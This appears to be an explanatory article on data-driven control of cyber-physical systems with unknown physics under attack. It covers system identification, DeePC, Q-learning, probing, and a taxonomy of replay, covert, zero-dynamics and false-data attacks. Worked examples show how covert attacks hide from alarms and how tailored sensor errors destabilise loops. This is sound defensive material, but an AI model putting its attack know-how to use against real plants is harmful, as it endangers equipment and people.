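# Learned decision-making in cyber-physical systems under attack, when the physical model is unknown

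## Cyber-physical systems and how they make decisions

A cyber-physical system is a physical process controlled by software. Sensors measure the process, a computer works out a command, and motors, valves or switches carry it out. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), in its funding call *Cyber-Physical Systems*, defines these as engineered systems that depend on "the seamless integration of computational algorithms and physical components". *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016) gives surgical robots, self-driving cars and the smart grid as examples, and *Smart Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bertino and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2025) adds smart houses and industrial control systems.

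Bertino and Nadjm-Tehrani point out that a break-in to a cyber-physical system can damage equipment or endanger people as well as leak data. The software also has to meet deadlines, so a security check that delays a command can itself cause harm.

### Once round the loop

Control engineers call the physical process the plant. In a car that keeps itself in its lane, the plant is the moving car, and its state is its distance from the middle of the lane, its direction and its speed at a given moment. Cameras and motion sensors measure part of this state. A network carries the measurements to a computer, over a few metres of cable in a car or hundreds of kilometres in a power grid. Because sensors are noisy and rarely cover the whole state, an estimator on the computer combines the new measurements with a prediction from the previous moment. The controller, the rule that turns measurements into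 inputs, then computes a command such as a steering angle. The network carries the command to the actuators, which in this car are the steering motor and the brakes. The car moves, and the loop starts again.

Real systems nest several such loops. *Digital Guardians* (Bagchi, Kim et al., 2026), a survey of resilience in these systems, divides the software of an autonomous vehicle into perception, planning and control. Perception builds a picture of the surroundings from depth sensors. Planning works on three timescales at once: the whole trip, the next few seconds, and fractions of a second. Control turns the planned path into steering, acceleration and braking within a few milliseconds. Other vehicles or roadside computers can take over part of the perception and planning by radio, but control must stay on board because no wireless link is reliably that fast.

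The network should be treated as a separate part of the control loop because the signals it delivers can differ from the signals sent. *A Secure Control Learning Framework for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhou, Vamvoudakis and colleagues, 2020) models this difference by adding attack signals. The sensors send measurements y, but the controller receives y plus an attack signal. The controller sends commands u, but the actuators receive u plus another attack signal. Both attack signals are zero in normal operation. Under attack, they are non-zero for a fixed set of sensors and actuators, which the defender does not know. Because the controller acts on the measurements it receives and not directly on the plant's state, anyone who can change those measurements can change the commands without touching the controller's code.

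### The equations, and what stability means

Most of the theory rests on two lines:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + w(t)

y(t) = C x(t) + v(t)

The time step is t. The state x(t) is a list of numbers that, together with future inputs and disturbances, determines the plant's future behavior. The input u(t) is the list of commands, and the measurement y(t) is the list of sensor readings. The matrix A describes how the state would change on its own, B describes how strongly each command affects each part of the state, and C describes which parts of the state, or combinations of them, the sensors report. The noise terms are w(t), which disturbs the plant itself, as a gust of wind disturbs a car, and v(t), which is sensor error. A model is a set of equations of this kind with the numbers filled in. A linear model is often accurate enough for design near a normal operating point, although real plants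 are seldom exactly linear. Zhou and colleagues write the same plant in continuous time, with a rate of change in place of x(t+1).

Suppose the controller applies u(t) = −K x(t), where K is a matrix of gains that sets how strongly it corrects each deviation. Substituting this into the first equation gives x(t+1) = (A − BK) x(t) + w(t). The loop is stable if, without noise, the state returns to zero from every starting point. For a linear plant, this happens exactly when every eigenvalue of A − BK has magnitude below one. An eigenvalue is, roughly, the factor by which a matrix stretches or shrinks a state pointing in a particular direction. Noise of constant variance keeps the state of a stable loop fluctuating with a constant spread, while deviations in an unstable loop grow until something breaks or a safety device trips.

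A plant with a single state makes all this easy to check by hand. Let

x(t+1) = a x(t) + b u(t) + w(t), with a = 1.2 and b = 1,

where w has mean zero and variance 1 and is independent from one step to the next, and the sensor reads x exactly. Read x as the distance from where the operator wants the plant to be. Without control the distance grows by 20% a step. It doubles about every four steps, and a deviation of 1 exceeds 38 after twenty steps, even with no noise at all.

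With the feedback u = −k x, the plant becomes x(t+1) = (1.2 − k) x(t) + w(t). It is stable when 1.2 − k lies between −1 and 1, so k must lie between 0.2 and 2.2. Each step multiplies the variance of the state by (1.2 − k)² and the noise adds 1, so the long-run variance V satisfies V = (1.2 − k)² V + 1, which gives V = 1 / (1 − (1.2 − k)²). The mean squared input, a simple measure of control effort, is k² V.

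| Gain k | Factor 1.2 − k | Behaviour | Variance of x | Mean squared input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | runs away | unbounded | 0 |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | drifts without limit | unbounded | unbounded |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | returns slowly | 5.26 | 0.47 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | returns quickly | 1.33 | 0.65 |
| 1.2 | 0 | returns in one step | 1.00 | 1.44 |
| 2.1 | −0.9 | overshoots from side to side | 5.26 | 23.2 |
| 2.5 | −1.3 | swings ever wider | unbounded | unbounded |

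A gain k that is too large is as dangerous as one that is too small. The safe interval for k depends on the plant. With b = 1, it runs from a − 1 to a + 1, so a designer who does not know a cannot locate it. If b were −1, every positive k would push the plant away faster. A designer without a model has to find a workable gain from recorded data or by trying inputs on the running plant.

### Where AI enters the loop

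A cyber-physical system can use machine learning for perception, modeling, control, attack detection, or all four.

Learned perception processes raw sensor data before it reaches the estimator. In a self-driving car, for example, a neural network turns camera images into positions of lane markings and other cars, and the rest of the control loop treats these positions as the measurement y. The network's errors depend on the scene, so the independent noise term v(t) in the textbook equation describes them poorly.

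A learned model replaces equations that engineers would otherwise derive from physics. *Synchronous Reinforcement Learning-Based Control for Cognitive Autonomy* (Vamvoudakis and Kokolakis, 2020) describes the older form of this, indirect adaptive control. This method estimates the plant's parameters from data, then solves the design equations as if the estimates were the true values. In the running example, that means estimating a and b from recorded x and u, then choosing k.

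A controller can also be learned directly, without a model. In reinforcement learning, the learner applies inputs, receives a reward or a cost, and adjusts its decision rule, called a policy. *An Integrated Reactive and Proactive Adversarial Learning for Cyber-Physical-Human Systems* (Vamvoudakis and Jiang, 2024) reports a near-optimal lane-changing controller learned this way from a vehicle's recorded inputs and states. The controller was tested in traffic simulations and in the laboratory, but not yet on the road. Bertino and Nadjm-Tehrani describe Jarvis, a system that runs the devices in a smart home. Before it optimises, Jarvis records what the household does during a learning phase, in which the user approves or performs the actions. It then permits only the changes of state that occurred often enough in that record. This protection is sensible, but its quality depends on the learning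 phase.

Attack detectors usually work with the residual, the difference between a measurement and its prediction. Zhou and colleagues run many estimators side by side, each using a different subset of the sensors, and raise an alarm when a weighted square of the residual crosses a threshold. After an alarm, reinforcement learning computes a new controller by solving a game in which the defender minimises a cost and the attacker maximises it. The estimators contain the matrices A and B, so the alarm requires a model even though the response is learned. A learned detector avoids this by learning the pattern of normal operation from past data, but examples are scarce. Bagchi and colleagues note that data from physical systems are expensive to collect and label, and include few records of failures and hardly any of catastrophic ones.

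### Three demands on one controller

A controller is robust if it keeps a stated guarantee, such as stability, for every disturbance or model error in a stated set. It is optimal if no other controller in the class under comparison achieves a lower value of the objective function, which typically adds up deviations and control effort over time. It is scalable if the data, computation and communication it needs stay manageable as the plant gains states, sensors and devices.

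Engineers can often meet these demands one at a time. Vamvoudakis and Kokolakis explain that optimal control traditionally minimises a cost but needs complete knowledge of the plant in advance, while adaptive control copes with an unknown plant but does not usually aim for the lowest cost. They present reinforcement learning as a way to combine the two. In their view, exact modelling of complex systems is mostly infeasible, and a solution computed in advance goes wrong when the plant drifts.

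An adversary can also complicate how cyber-physical systems make decisions. The IEEE Control Systems Society (2019) argues in a research brief that, because these systems depend on human actions, malicious people could take control of them. Tampere University cites a real case, the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, which cut power to hundreds of thousands of customers for six hours.

Robustness, optimality and scalability become hard to achieve together when the model is missing and an adversary is present, partly because the missing model has to come from data, which arrive through the same sensors and network that an attacker may reach. The attack can even happen before the controller exists. *Stealthy Sensor Attacks Against Direct Data-Driven Controllers* (2025) studies tampering during the learning phase and finds, in numerical examples, that a few iterations of an attack-design algorithm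 can severely degrade the resulting controller.

Suppose the data in the running example, whether or not an attacker has altered them, let the designer conclude only that a lies between 0.4 and 2.0. A gain that stabilises every plant in that range must lie between 1.0 and 1.4. This excludes the smaller gain k = 0.7, although on the true plant it holds the variance to 1.33 with a mean squared input of 0.65. Every gain still allowed needs a mean squared input above 1.04, so a designer who needs to keep inputs small gives up optimality for robustness. If the range of possible values of a is 2 or wider, no fixed gain stabilises every plant in it.

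Each of these problems is worse in a larger system. A plant with 1,000 states has a matrix A with a million entries, many of which may be unknown, and more devices give an attacker more places to start. Defences also grow with the system. For example, the monitor of Zhou and colleagues needs one estimator for each subset of sensors of a chosen size. With ten sensors and up to two under attack, subsets of six are enough, which means 210 estimators. With forty sensors and up to eight under attack, the same rule gives subsets of 24, which means about 63 billion estimators.

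Control researchers, among them Kyriakos Vamvoudakis of the Georgia Institute of Technology, deserve much of the credit for posing the problem in this joint form. In *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Smart, Secure, and Efficient Cyber-Physical Autonomy* (2019), Vamvoudakis attributed the slow deployment of such devices to their sensitivity to modelling accuracy and their vulnerability to failures and malicious attacks. His later project with Jiang, whose abstract appears on CPS-VO, an online hub for researchers in the field, seeks guarantees of stability, optimality and robustness for policies whose observations someone may be manipulating. Others came to the same combination by studying large systems. *Robust, Deep, and Reinforcement Learning for Management of Communication and Power Networks* (2022), a doctoral thesis, pursues both scalability and robustness in unknown and possibly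 adversarial settings, and the Tampere project lists size, tight coupling between computers and physics, and exposure to attack as the obstacles to optimal operation. These are the researchers' goals, and how far anyone can achieve them depends heavily on the plant.

In a power grid, the plant is all the generators, lines and loads together, and supply must match demand from second to second. Engineers know the physics of each component well, but demand, solar output and switching change through the day, and the companies that own different parts of the grid do not share the details.

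For a self-driving car, the plant is the vehicle and the traffic around it. Tyre grip and load vary from trip to trip, and nobody has equations for what other drivers will do.

In a brain-machine interface, the plant is the user's nervous system together with the attached device, such as a robotic arm or the wearable brain-state decoder in CPS-VO's *2021 CPS PI Meeting Demonstrations*. No known equations map a particular person's neural activity to their intentions, and the relation changes as electrodes move and the user learns to work the device.

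## What it means for the physical model to be unknown

An engineer may lack a usable model because the equations are unknown, their parameter values are unknown or out of date, or using them takes too much computing time. Each problem shows up differently in the data and needs a different remedy.

### Four cases, and how they differ from noise

In the mildest case, the engineer knows the form of the equations but not the parameters. In the running example, the engineer knows that x(t+1) = a x(t) + b u(t) + w(t) but doesn't know a and b. *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Khan, Beena and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 186 studies, gives friction as a typical case, since designers usually know the coefficient only roughly.

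Unknown structure is worse, because the form of the equations is wrong or missing. Designers often leave out nonlinear effects and secondary motions to keep a model manageable. Suppose the true plant is x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) − 0.01 x(t)³ + u(t) + w(t). A linear model with a = 1.2 is accurate near zero. At x = 5 with no input, it predicts 6, while the plant goes to 4.75 on average, and no single value of a is right in both places. Sometimes there are no equations to start from, and Coulson, Lygeros and Dörfler (2018), in *Data-Enabled Predictive Control*, mention systems with a human in the loop as an example.

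A model that is accurate when built can also become inaccurate later. Khan and colleagues list changing payloads, wear and draining batteries as causes. In the running example, if a rises from 1.2 to 1.4, the gain k = 0.3, which used to stabilize the plant, gives a factor of 1.1, and the plant becomes unstable.

In the fourth case the engineer has good equations that take too long to solve. Coulson and colleagues cite fluid dynamics, where models can be too complex for control design. One remedy is to run the slow computation in advance for many states and train a neural network to copy the resulting commands. In their tutorial *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) note that such a network often runs much faster than the original computation and takes the same time at every step, though few have been used on real hardware.

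Random noise differs from an unknown model because someone who knew a and b exactly still could not predict w(t), and more data would not lower its variance. The residual helps to distinguish the cases. With the right model, the residual in the running example is just w, with variance 1 and no pattern. If the engineer believes that a is 1.0, the residual is 0.2x + w, which depends on the state, and a better estimate of a removes the dependence. A missing cubic term leaves a curve in the residual that no choice of a and b removes. Drift makes a pattern appear in a residual that had none. An exact but slow model leaves only noise in the residual, but its prediction arrives after the command was due.

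The boundary between randomness and missing knowledge is not always sharp. Khan and colleagues treat changing weather as randomness, but they treat it as missing knowledge if the designers modelled it or tested for it badly.

### Estimating a model, then designing

The oldest way to control a plant without a given model is to estimate one from recorded data and then design the controller as usual. Engineers call the estimation step system identification. In the running example, a noise-free record of two steps is enough to find a and b. The plant starts at x = 1 and moves to 1.2 with input 0, then to 2.44 with input 1. The first step gives a = 1.2. The second gives 1.2 × 1.2 + b = 2.44, so b = 1.

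With noise, the engineer records many more steps and looks for the best fit. For a plant with several states and inputs, let M be the matrix whose columns each hold one recorded state with the input below it, and let X⁺ hold the states that followed. Least squares picks the estimates  and B̂ that make the sum of squared prediction errors as small as possible. As Schoellig and colleagues write it, the solution is

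[Â B̂] = X⁺ Mᵀ (M Mᵀ)⁻¹,

provided that M Mᵀ has an inverse. The computation grows only in proportion to the number of samples, although even a truly linear plant can need a great deal of data before the estimates settle.

The designer can then treat the estimates as exact, as in indirect adaptive control. A more careful designer uses finite-sample statistical bounds on the estimation errors. If Δ_A and Δ_B are the errors in the two matrices, the true plant behaves exactly like the estimated one with the disturbance w replaced by Δ_A x + Δ_B u + w. If the errors, x, u and w are all bounded, this combined disturbance is bounded too, and the designer can apply standard robust design methods.

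### Going from recorded data to commands

The same two recorded steps can produce a command without working out a or b. Because the plant is linear, any multiple or sum of recorded steps is also a step the plant could take. Multiplying the first step by 2.44 and the second by −1.2, then adding the results, gives a step with state 2.44 − 1.44 = 1, input −1.2, and next state 2.928 − 2.928 = 0. So the command −1.2 brings the plant from x = 1 to zero in one step, which corresponds to the gain k = 1.2.

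Willems' fundamental lemma, which Jan Willems and coworkers published in 2005, extends this idea to whole trajectories, including those of plants whose full state is not measured. It uses a Hankel matrix, whose columns are overlapping windows of a recorded signal. For example, cutting the inputs 0, 1, 1, −1 into windows of length two gives a matrix with the rows (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −1). The window length is called the depth of the matrix.

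An input is persistently exciting of order L if its Hankel matrix of depth L has full row rank, meaning that no row is a linear combination of the others. The four inputs above are persistently exciting of order two, but a constant input is not, because both rows of its Hankel matrix are the same. *Willems' Fundamental Lemma for State-space Systems and its Extension to Multiple Datasets* (van Waarde, De Persis and colleagues, 2020) gives an elementary proof of the lemma for the kind of equations used here. The lemma applies to a linear, noise-free plant that is controllable, meaning that its inputs can steer the state anywhere. If the plant has n states and the recorded input is persistently exciting of order n + L, the trajectories of length L that the plant can produce are exactly the linear combinations of the recorded windows, so the record can be used in place of the matrices A, B and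 C.

Coulson and colleagues turned the lemma into a controller, data-enabled predictive control (DeePC). It works as follows:

1. Before operation, the engineer applies a persistently exciting input, records inputs and measurements, and cuts them into windows. Each window has a short "past" part and a longer "future" part.
2. At each moment of operation, the algorithm considers only those combinations of windows whose past part matches the latest inputs and measurements. If the past part is long enough, this match fixes the plant's present state without anyone computing it.
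3. Among these combinations, the algorithm picks the one whose future part costs least while respecting limits on inputs and measurements.
4. The controller applies the first input of that future, takes a new measurement and returns to step 2.

Model predictive control, a standard industrial method, follows the same routine but predicts with equations. Coulson and colleagues proved that the two methods give the same commands for a noise-free linear plant.

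The lemma also determines how much data the engineer must collect. With m inputs, n states, a past of T steps and a future of L steps, the record needs at least (m + 1)(T + L + n) − 1 samples. Schoellig and colleagues tested this on a simulated car with one input, two states, a past of 4 steps and a future of 20, for which the minimum is 51 samples. On flat ground, the optimisation had no solution with far fewer samples. With 51, the car behaved as it did under predictive control with the exact model, and more data brought no improvement.

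The next test used bumpy ground and noisy measurements, which violated the lemma's assumptions. DeePC needed more data, and some error remained however much it had. To cope with noise, designers let the combination of recorded trajectories match recent measurements only approximately, and they penalize large weights in that combination so that the algorithm does not rely on chance patterns in the data. With well-chosen penalties, DeePC performed nearly as well as predictive control based on the flat-ground model, which was itself only an approximation.

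The method also requires a lot of computation. With a direct solver, the work at each step grows with the cube of the number of windows. *RDS-DeePC* (2025) estimates that a record of 5,000 samples requires about 60 billion operations for every command.

### Learning from measured costs

Q-learning, a well-known form of reinforcement learning, estimates a function Q(x, u), the total future cost of applying input u in state x and acting well afterwards. A controller that has this function can find the best command by choosing the u with the lowest cost. Vamvoudakis and Kokolakis recall that Watkins proved in 1989 that Q-learning eventually finds an optimal policy when there are finitely many states and actions. In the running example, x can be any real number, so the learner cannot store a table entry for each state. But for a linear plant with a quadratic cost, a few coefficients describe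 the whole function.

Suppose each step costs x² + u², and the controller uses a fixed stabilising gain k. Apart from a constant due to noise, the future cost from state x is p x² for some number p that depends on k. Applying any input u now and returning to the gain k afterwards costs

Q(x, u) = x² + u² + p (a x + b u)² = h₁ x² + 2 h₂ x u + h₃ u²,

with h₁ = 1 + a²p, h₂ = a b p and h₃ = 1 + b²p. The input that makes this smallest is u = −(h₂/h₃) x. The learner needs h₂ and h₃ for this, but never a, b or p separately.

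The learner finds the coefficients from measured costs. The value of Q at one step should equal the cost just measured, minus the long-run average cost per step, plus the value of Q at the next state with the input that the gain k would choose there. Each recorded step gives one equation, disturbed by noise, and the learner looks for coefficients that satisfy these equations on average. It then improves the controller by replacing k with h₂/h₃ and evaluates the new controller in the same way, repeating these two steps in a procedure called policy iteration.

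The running example starts with the sluggish gain k = 0.3. With exact coefficients at each round, the gain changes to 1.02, then 0.81, then 0.79, where it stays. The average cost per step falls from 5.74 to 2.11 and then to 1.95. An engineer who knew a and b would get the same final gain from the Riccati equation, the standard equation for this problem. *Controller Identifiability* (Liu, 2026) gives the general matrix form of this equation.

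This simpler approach needs more data. For a plant with ten states and three inputs, least squares can recover A and B from 13 noise-free steps, because each step gives ten numbers, one for each state. The Q-function has 91 coefficients, and each step gives only one equation for them, so the learner needs at least 91 steps. Outside the linear case, a neural network usually replaces the quadratic formula and needs much more data. Schoellig and colleagues describe such model-free methods as typically "extremely data hungry" and without any safety guarantees of their own.

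### Why the controller has to disturb the plant

All three methods can fail on a plant that is already running well. Suppose the running example has always operated under u = −0.8x, a gain very close to the best one for the cost x² + u². The engineer then sees x(t+1) = 0.4 x(t) + w(t). The factor 0.4 equals a − 0.8b, so the record fits a = 1.2 and b = 1 just as well as a = 2 and b = 2, or any other pair with a = 0.4 + 0.8b. A longer record improves the estimate of 0.4 but doesn't help the engineer choose between the pairs.

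The difference between the two plants matters once the gain changes. With k = 0.3, the first plant has a factor of 0.9 and is stable, while the second has a factor of 1.4 and is unstable. The best gain is also different, at 0.79 for the first plant and 0.88 for the second.

Least squares fails because the recorded inputs are −0.8 times the recorded states, so M Mᵀ has no inverse. DeePC can only combine recorded windows, which all follow the old feedback, so it cannot predict the effect of any other command. The Q-learner cannot separate the coefficients of x², xu and u² because all three terms are multiples of x² in this data.

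The remedy is to add small random inputs e, so that u = −0.8x + e. With probing of variance s², the standard error of b after N steps is roughly 1/(s√N), which gives the following prices for learning b to within a standard error of 0.1:

| Variance of the probing | Variance of x | Mean squared input | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.19 | 0.76 | never enough |
| 0.01 | 1.20 | 0.78 | 10,000 |
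| 0.25 | 1.49 | 1.20 | 400 |
| 1 | 2.38 | 2.52 | 100 |

Switching between two gains also works. If k = 0.8 gives a factor of 0.4 and k = 1 gives a factor of 0.2, raising k by 0.2 lowers the factor by 0.2, so b = 1 and a = 1.2.

Some gaps in the data are harmless. Liu calls a change in the plant invisible if the plant behaves the same way under the present feedback, and asks whether such a change alters the best gain. In one of his examples, a second input acts on a part of the plant that has no memory. The best command for that input is zero however strongly it acts, so the learner doesn't need to know its strength. In the running example, with both a and b unknown, the invisible changes do alter the best gain. Liu proved that in such cases, for plants close to a known one, regret (how much worse the learner does in total than the best controller) grows like the square root of the running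 time instead of its logarithm.

Probing can be hard in practice. Operators may refuse to disturb a plant that is supplying customers, and van Waarde and colleagues point out that a record of normal operation may contain too little variation to reveal the dynamics. If the plant is unstable, deviations can also grow too large during a long experiment. With a past of one step and a future of 20, DeePC needs 43 samples from the running example, and without feedback a deviation of 1 would exceed 2,000 by the last sample. Van Waarde and colleagues extend the lemma to several short records, which together can be persistently exciting even if none is on its own. An engineer can then stop each run before the deviation grows too large, or use archived records.

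### Model first, or straight to the controller?

Control researchers call the first method indirect, because it goes through a model, and the other two direct. They have argued for years over which approach is better.

One argument for direct methods is that they avoid the work of building a model. *Fast-DeePC* (2026) argues that this is often the hardest part of designing a controller, while plants already collect operating data routinely. *Data-Driven Stochastic Control* (2025) adds that the indirect approach is more complex because it has two stages, and *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), a survey, notes that practitioners often prefer methods that skip the model. Fitting a model for accurate prediction also takes effort on details that the controller may never need, such as the strength of Liu's useless second input. Coulson and colleagues reported that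 DeePC outperformed model identification followed by predictive control in a simulation of a quadcopter, which is a nonlinear and noisy system. *Neural Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2024) attributes such results to suitable penalties, which introduce a small systematic error but reduce sensitivity to noise.

However, an engineer can inspect a model, compare its predictions with fresh data and put error bounds on it. In the running example, 400 steps with probing of variance 0.25 give standard errors of about 0.09 for a and 0.10 for b. If the estimates equal the true values, the ranges within two standard errors are 1.02 to 1.38 for a and 0.8 to 1.2 for b. Every gain between 0.48 and 1.68 stabilises every plant in those ranges. The engineer can check this before applying the new gain to the plant.

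A model also gives engineers a way to use prior knowledge about the plant. *Direct and Indirect Data-Driven Control with Prior Information about the Equilibrium Manifold* (2026) considers the case where the engineer already knows where the plant can come to rest. The indirect method can use this knowledge explicitly to design the controller, but the direct method studied there cannot. The direct design contains a hidden model of the plant that can be reconstructed, but this model is likely to be less accurate than an identified one.

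The most detailed recent comparison favours identifying a model first. Vuille, Berger and Jungers (2026), in *Direct vs. Indirect Data-Driven Control*, simulated a network that switches between three unknown patterns of connection. The indirect method needed about 800 samples to certify stability with 95% confidence, while the direct method needed about 2,200 and ran more slowly. When one measurement in 250 carried much larger noise, only the indirect method still gave a useful answer. Its identification step discards the samples that fit worst, while the direct method requires its stability condition to hold for every sample, so a few bad samples can make its result useless. This is a single benchmark for proving stability, not for designing a controller, and Vuille and colleagues expect that a more robust direct method could close part of the gap.

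For linear plants, the two routes differ less than they appear to. Both assume linearity, although DeePC does not estimate A and B, and both used the same five numbers in the two-step record above. Vuille and colleagues cite earlier work showing that, for such plants, the right penalties can make some direct and indirect formulations equivalent. *Robust data-driven model-reference control of linear perturbed systems via sliding mode generation* (2026) notes that an identified model can be of limited use when disturbances are strong, while direct methods can be harder to analyse and compute. It points to "bridging" methods that trade these weaknesses against each other. Identification looks like the better default where the engineer knows the form of the equations and expects some bad data. The direct route is more attractive where any manageable model would have the wrong form, although its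 guarantees are also weakest there. Both routes need untampered records, and Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson (2026), in *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data*, proved that no test on partly unprotected records alone can certify that the records are untampered.

In practice, engineers use all of these methods. Schoellig and colleagues review 182 papers from a decade of conference sessions and find both learned models combined with predictive control and policies trained by reinforcement learning. DeePC and related methods now have proofs of stability and robustness, but extending them to nonlinear plants remains a major challenge. Reinforcement learning has produced some of the most striking results, in drone racing and four-legged walking. Yet engineers commonly train robot policies in a simulator before running them on hardware, so a "model-free" policy often depends on a model that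 someone built. Engineers randomly vary the simulator's parameters to cover what they do not know about the real machine, and it is hard to tell in advance how much this reduces performance.

Drift is the least settled of the four cases. The open problems listed by Schoellig and colleagues include learning continually on a changing plant with limited memory and computing time, without losing the guarantees. They also call for benchmarks that compare methods on performance and on the data and prior knowledge they need. Only 38 of the 182 papers came with open code, which makes such comparisons harder.

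## How an adversary differs from noise and from a fault

A drifting plant and a tampered sensor can leave the same pattern in the residual, but they need different remedies. Noise comes from chance, like a gust of wind, while a fault comes from breakage, like a sensor that sticks at one value. An adversary chooses the disturbance for its effect and can choose another when the defender changes the controller or the alarm.

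Teixeira, Shames and colleagues (2012), in *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries*, put all three into one equation:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B ũ(t) + G w(t) + F f(t)

Here w is noise and f is the effect of a fault. The command that reaches the actuators is written ũ because an attacker may alter commands and measurements in transit, as in the model of Zhou and colleagues. The attack signal is g(K, I), where K is what the attacker knows about the system and I is the signals the attacker has read so far. Noise and faults depend on neither K nor I. The term f also includes deliberate physical damage, such as pumping water out of a canal, because the plant responds to it in the same way as to a breakdown.

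### Why averaging and spare sensors can fail

Averaging reduces noise because independent errors partly cancel. If nine sensors each have an error of variance 1, the error of their average has variance 1/9. But an attacker who controls one of the nine can add 90 to its reading and move the average by 10.

Taking the median instead would defeat that attacker and also cope with a broken sensor. Suppose three sensors fail independently, each with a 1% chance in a given year. The median goes wrong only if at least two fail, a chance of about 0.03%. But if all three accept the same password, an attacker who steals it can falsify most of the readings, and the 0.03% no longer applies. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report*, written by Poland's national computer emergency team after attacks in December 2025, describes reusing accounts and passwords across facilities as common practice in the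 industry.

An attacker can also tailor the disturbance to the controller. In the running example, suppose the sensor reading has an error no larger than 2. The table shows how far this error pushes the state from its target once the loop has settled, leaving out the noise w. For the random error, the table gives the root mean square distance.

| Error in the reading | Gain k = 0.7 | Gain k = 2.1 |
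|---|---|---|
| Random, +2 or −2 with equal chance | 1.6 | 9.6 |
| Constant, +2 at every step | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| Alternating, +2 then −2 | 0.9 | 42 |

A badly calibrated sensor produces the constant error at any gain. An attacker who knows that k = 2.1 would choose the alternating error, because it reinforces the loop's overshoot. If the engineer then lowers the gain to 0.7, the alternating error does little harm, but the attacker can switch to the constant one. The engineer therefore has to judge each gain by its worst row. An engineer who tested k = 2.1 only against random errors would expect a deviation of about 10, but an attacker could cause one of 42.

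### Three resources, and the attacks they allow

Teixeira and colleagues classify attackers along three dimensions: knowledge of the model (the plant, the controller and the attack detector), the ability to read signals, and the ability to change or block them. Reading signals cannot disturb the plant by itself, but it provides information for other attacks.

| Attack | Knowledge of the model | Reading signals | Changing signals | How it works in principle |
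|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | none | no | blocks them | Fresh measurements or commands stop arriving. |
| Replay | none for the replay itself | yes | yes, where recorded | Old, normal readings cover up a disturbance of the plant. |
| False data injection | limited to full | in some versions | yes | The attacker adds a chosen error to readings or commands. |
| Zero-dynamics | exact model of the plant | no | commands | Altered commands move the state in a way that cancels out at the sensors. |
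| Covert | full | yes | commands and readings | The attacker moves the plant and subtracts the effect from the readings. |

Denial of service requires the least from an attacker, yet it can be enough to harm an unstable plant. Suppose the controller in the running example uses k = 0.7, sees x = 1 and then keeps acting on that reading because nothing more arrives. Even without noise, the state is at −12 ten steps later. Plants whose state doesn't grow without control are safer. Teixeira and colleagues cite a theorem that a loop with such a plant stays stable under random blocking, as long as some messages still get through. Blocked messages are easy to notice, but operators may blame a poor network.

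A replay attack is harder to hide when the attacker controls only some of the sensors, because the others still register the disturbance. A zero-dynamics attack requires a plant whose state can move without changing the sensor readings. This is impossible in the running example, where the one sensor reads the one state. Where it is possible, the plant determines whether the hidden motion fades by itself or grows geometrically.

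Lacking a model of the physical system hampers the attacker as well as the defender, and the covert attack shows this most clearly. Suppose an attacker on the running example adds 1 to every command and subtracts the calculated effect from every reading. After ten steps the state has moved by 26, but the controller's readings still look normal. If the attacker wrongly believes that a is 1.1, a discrepancy of 0.1 appears in the readings at the second step and then keeps growing.

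An attacker may be able to make up for missing knowledge by reading signals. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems* (ud din and Ahmed, 2026) simulates a small electric vehicle keeping its lane at 20 km/h. The attacker had no equations for the vehicle and no details of its alarms, but could record normal traffic on its internal network and alter one signal. Using a statistical model fitted to the recordings, the attacker pushed the vehicle 1.25 m sideways, past the lane edge 0.9 m away. Seven monitors, each set to give false alarms 1% of the time, raised alarms less than 2.4% of the time during this attack, compared with 66–100% of the time during conventional attacks. The result comes from a simulation in which the attacker already had network access and long, clean recordings. Even so, it is a good reason not to trust a detector tested only on crude disturbances.

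### A hijacked battery fleet or a badly tuned one?

Large batteries on the power grid earn money by absorbing power when the grid's frequency rises and releasing it when the frequency falls. In Help Net Security's *A battery storage cyberattack would look exactly like a badly tuned controller*, Rafael Narezzi, chief executive of the security firm Centrii, explains that a battery that goes from full charging to full discharging in under a second may be doing what the grid operator pays for. Such a sudden swing is therefore not evidence of an attack.

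Redundancy helps less against an attacker than against a fault. One broken battery among hundreds hardly matters, but a few cloud platforms control many batteries across sites with different owners. Anyone who takes over such a platform can charge or discharge all its batteries at once.

Narezzi proposes looking at the timing of the response. A healthy battery counteracts a deviation in frequency, while a hijacked one could be made to amplify it. In the running example, which can stand in for the grid here, the feedback u = −0.3x multiplies the deviation by 0.9 at every step, so it shrinks. With the sign reversed, the factor is 1.5 and the deviation grows. However, a technician who types the gain with the wrong sign would produce an identical record. The timing test can therefore distinguish a harmful response from a helpful one, but not whether an attack or a mistake caused the harm.

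Narezzi therefore adds two clues from outside the signal: the misbehaving sites share only the platform, and nobody has logged a change to the tuning. A faulty software update on the platform could also produce both. To tell an attack from a faulty update, investigators would need records of who sent which command, but battery manufacturers and trading platforms hold those records, not the grid operator.

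Spain's blackout of 28 April 2025 shows how long it can take to tell a fault from an attack. The grid oscillated at 0.63 hertz before it collapsed. A panel of 49 experts took until March 2026 to conclude that the causes were oscillations, voltage control and protection equipment, and that there was no cyberattack. The power plants that disconnected first had kept no recordings of the event.

Nobody is known to have blacked out a grid by hijacking batteries. Centrii's estimates of how many batteries an attacker would need range from 11 for a regional grid to 1,500 for Texas, and the firm does not reconcile them. Even so, the controller has to limit the harm from a bad signal before anyone knows where it came from, because an operator has seconds to respond and may wait months to learn the cause.

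### What attackers have done to real plants

Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, is the classic example of an attacker with all three resources. Teixeira and colleagues note that it could record and manipulate data on the control network, and that its developers evidently knew a good deal about both the physical and digital parts of their target. In one of its modes of operation, it disrupted the physical process while the readings looked normal, which fits the replay pattern.

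The attackers who struck Polish energy sites on 29 December 2025 needed much less knowledge of the physics, and they changed no physical process. According to CERT Polska, they disabled equipment that links at least 30 wind and solar farms to grid operators. The operators lost contact with the farms, but the farms kept generating electricity. At a large heat and power plant serving nearly half a million customers, security software blocked malware meant to destroy data.

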